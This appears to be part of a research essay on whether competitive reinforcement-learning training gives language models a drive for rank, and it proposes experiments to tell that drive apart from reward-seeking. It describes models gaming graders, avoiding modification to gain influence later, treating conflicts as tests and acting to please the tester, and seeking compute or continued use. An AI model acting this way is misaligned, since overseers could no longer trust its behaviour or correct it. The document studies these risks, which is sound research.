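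A model that reliably follows its grader might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish between these motives, just as watching Ana in her meetings doesn't reveal whether she wants rank or a finished product. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that fit training equally well. After competitive training, these could include wanting points, wanting to win and wanting developers to keep using the model.

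A goal may also apply only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might think about its grader on coding tasks that resemble its training and never in ordinary conversation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how goals carry over to new settings by training agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced what the agents pursued. A prominent scoreboard might be such a feature for an agent trained in contests, which is a reason to include one in any test for a competitive drive.

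### Training on one game or on many

Whether training produces a narrow habit or a general goal may depend on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for measuring training pressures, predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, given the same amount of computing. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since every training environment has a reward.

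*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of when an AI will reason about reward and when it will learn to score well without doing so. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to become dominant. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) restates the mechanism, saying that rewarding a behaviour makes the AI more skilled at it and strengthens the motive behind it, and that both effects spread to other tasks in proportion to their similarity to the rewarded one.

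A rough calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose each game has a trick that works only in that game, and the model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use the trick as to use a general strategy. Each round of training multiplies the trick's weight by 1.1 and the general strategy's weight by 1.05.

With 200 rounds on a single game, the trick stays far ahead because it started ahead and grows faster. If the 200 rounds are divided among 20 games, each trick gets only ten rounds, so its weight grows by a factor of 2.6. The general strategy gets practice in every game, so its weight grows by a factor of about 17,000. Despite its poor start, it ends up nearly seven times as likely as the trick. This assumes that practice in one game helps fully in all the others. If it helped only a little, the tricks would again be more likely.

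#### What this implies for competitive games

Applying these models to contests is an inference that goes beyond the original work. Training on many competitive games should favour something more general than a habit of entering corridors. This could be a taste for winning, a habit of working out what earns points, or skill at predicting other players.

If every game is zero-sum, variety can't separate a taste for winning from an interest in points. A hundred such games could strengthen either.

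Games like the corridor, where trying to beat the other player lowers an agent's own score, would distinguish agents that want to beat others from agents that only want points. Against a partner that always enters, an agent that refuses to finish second scores 13 points fewer than one that accepts it. If the corridor is one of ten games and the rest are zero-sum, the difference averages 1.3 points a game, so training should gradually favour the agent that only wants points. Developers who want to avoid a taste for beating others should therefore vary the payoffs as well as the games. However, this could favour reward-seeking, which has its own dangers when the grader is absent or easy to fool.

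*SPIRAL* doesn't test whether competitive habits carry over to other settings. Training on three games instead of one raised the model's average score by only 1.1 points, but that score measures skill, and three games don't provide much variety.

Developers could also train a model to value rank by rewarding rank directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A company that wants good financial advice might reward its model for a high place on a leaderboard, because good advisers tend to rank high. If it did this in every training environment, making the environments more varied would only strengthen the model's preference for rank.

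### An experiment to separate a drive from a strategy

Researchers could test whether rivalry itself creates a drive for status by training some copies of a model with rivals and others without, keeping everything else the same. They could then test all the copies in a setting where rank is visible but brings no reward.

The task might be planning delivery routes. With a rival, two copies of the model plan routes for the same deliveries, and the copy with the shorter route scores 1 while the other scores 0. Without a rival, a copy scores 1 if its route is shorter than a target length. The target comes from a route that another copy planned, but the model is given only the number. The researchers would adjust the target so that the model succeeds half the time, as it does with a rival. Both groups would then get the same tasks, average reward and amount of computing.

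Another group should see other models' results but still earn its reward by beating the target. If it behaved like the group with rivals, comparison with others would be enough to explain the effect, without competition for reward.

Route planning has a weakness as a test of the evolutionary argument, because the best route doesn't depend on what the rival does. A second version could use the corridor. For the group without rivals, the researchers would replace the other robot with an automatic barrier that shuts as often as a partner would enter. The barrier would also have to shut less often if the robot kept going, since a real rival is exploitable partly because it learns to give way.

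#### A scoreboard that nobody reads

After training, every copy of the model would get unfamiliar work, such as sorting a library's records, next to a scoreboard that ranks several workers by speed. Rank earns no reward, no one reads the scoreboard, and the program deletes it at the end. The model can work carefully, sort ten records correctly and come third, or hurry, sort nine correctly and come first. The researchers could then lower the hurried total to seven or five to see how many correct records the model gives up for first place. They should also run the task with the scoreboard hidden, in case some copies hurry for reasons unrelated to rank.

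Telling the model that its place is worthless might not be enough. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a conflict between a grader and users as a test and choose whatever they think the tester wants. Training on invented documents, as in their experiment, could instead convince some copies that graders reward a high place and others that graders ignore it. In a last variation, the graders still ignore the board, but it now ranks the slowest worker first. The predictions differ:

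| What the training left behind | Graders reward a high place | Graders ignore the board | Graders ignore the board, and the slowest ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of hurrying | Hurries | Hurries | Hurries |
| Reward-seeking | Hurries | Works carefully | Works carefully |
| A drive for rank | Hurries | Hurries, up to some price | Works too slowly and sorts fewer records |

The reversed board changes how an agent gets ahead, which helps distinguish a drive from a habit. An agent that wants to be first will find the new way, while one that has only learned to hurry will keep hurrying. To rule out the possibility that the model seeks power as a means to something else, the documents also have to lead the model to believe that its rank can't bring it anything later, such as more computing power or a better chance of being kept in use.

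The original model needs the same tests because it may already give up some good work to come first, having learned from people who do. The effect of competitive training is how much more the copies trained with rivals give up than the copies trained without them. If both groups changed equally from the original, reinforcement learning in general would be the more likely cause.

Each group should contain many separately trained copies, because training runs with the same settings can end differently, as two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs did. Asking one copy a thousand questions would show precisely how that copy behaves but reveal almost nothing about rivalry.
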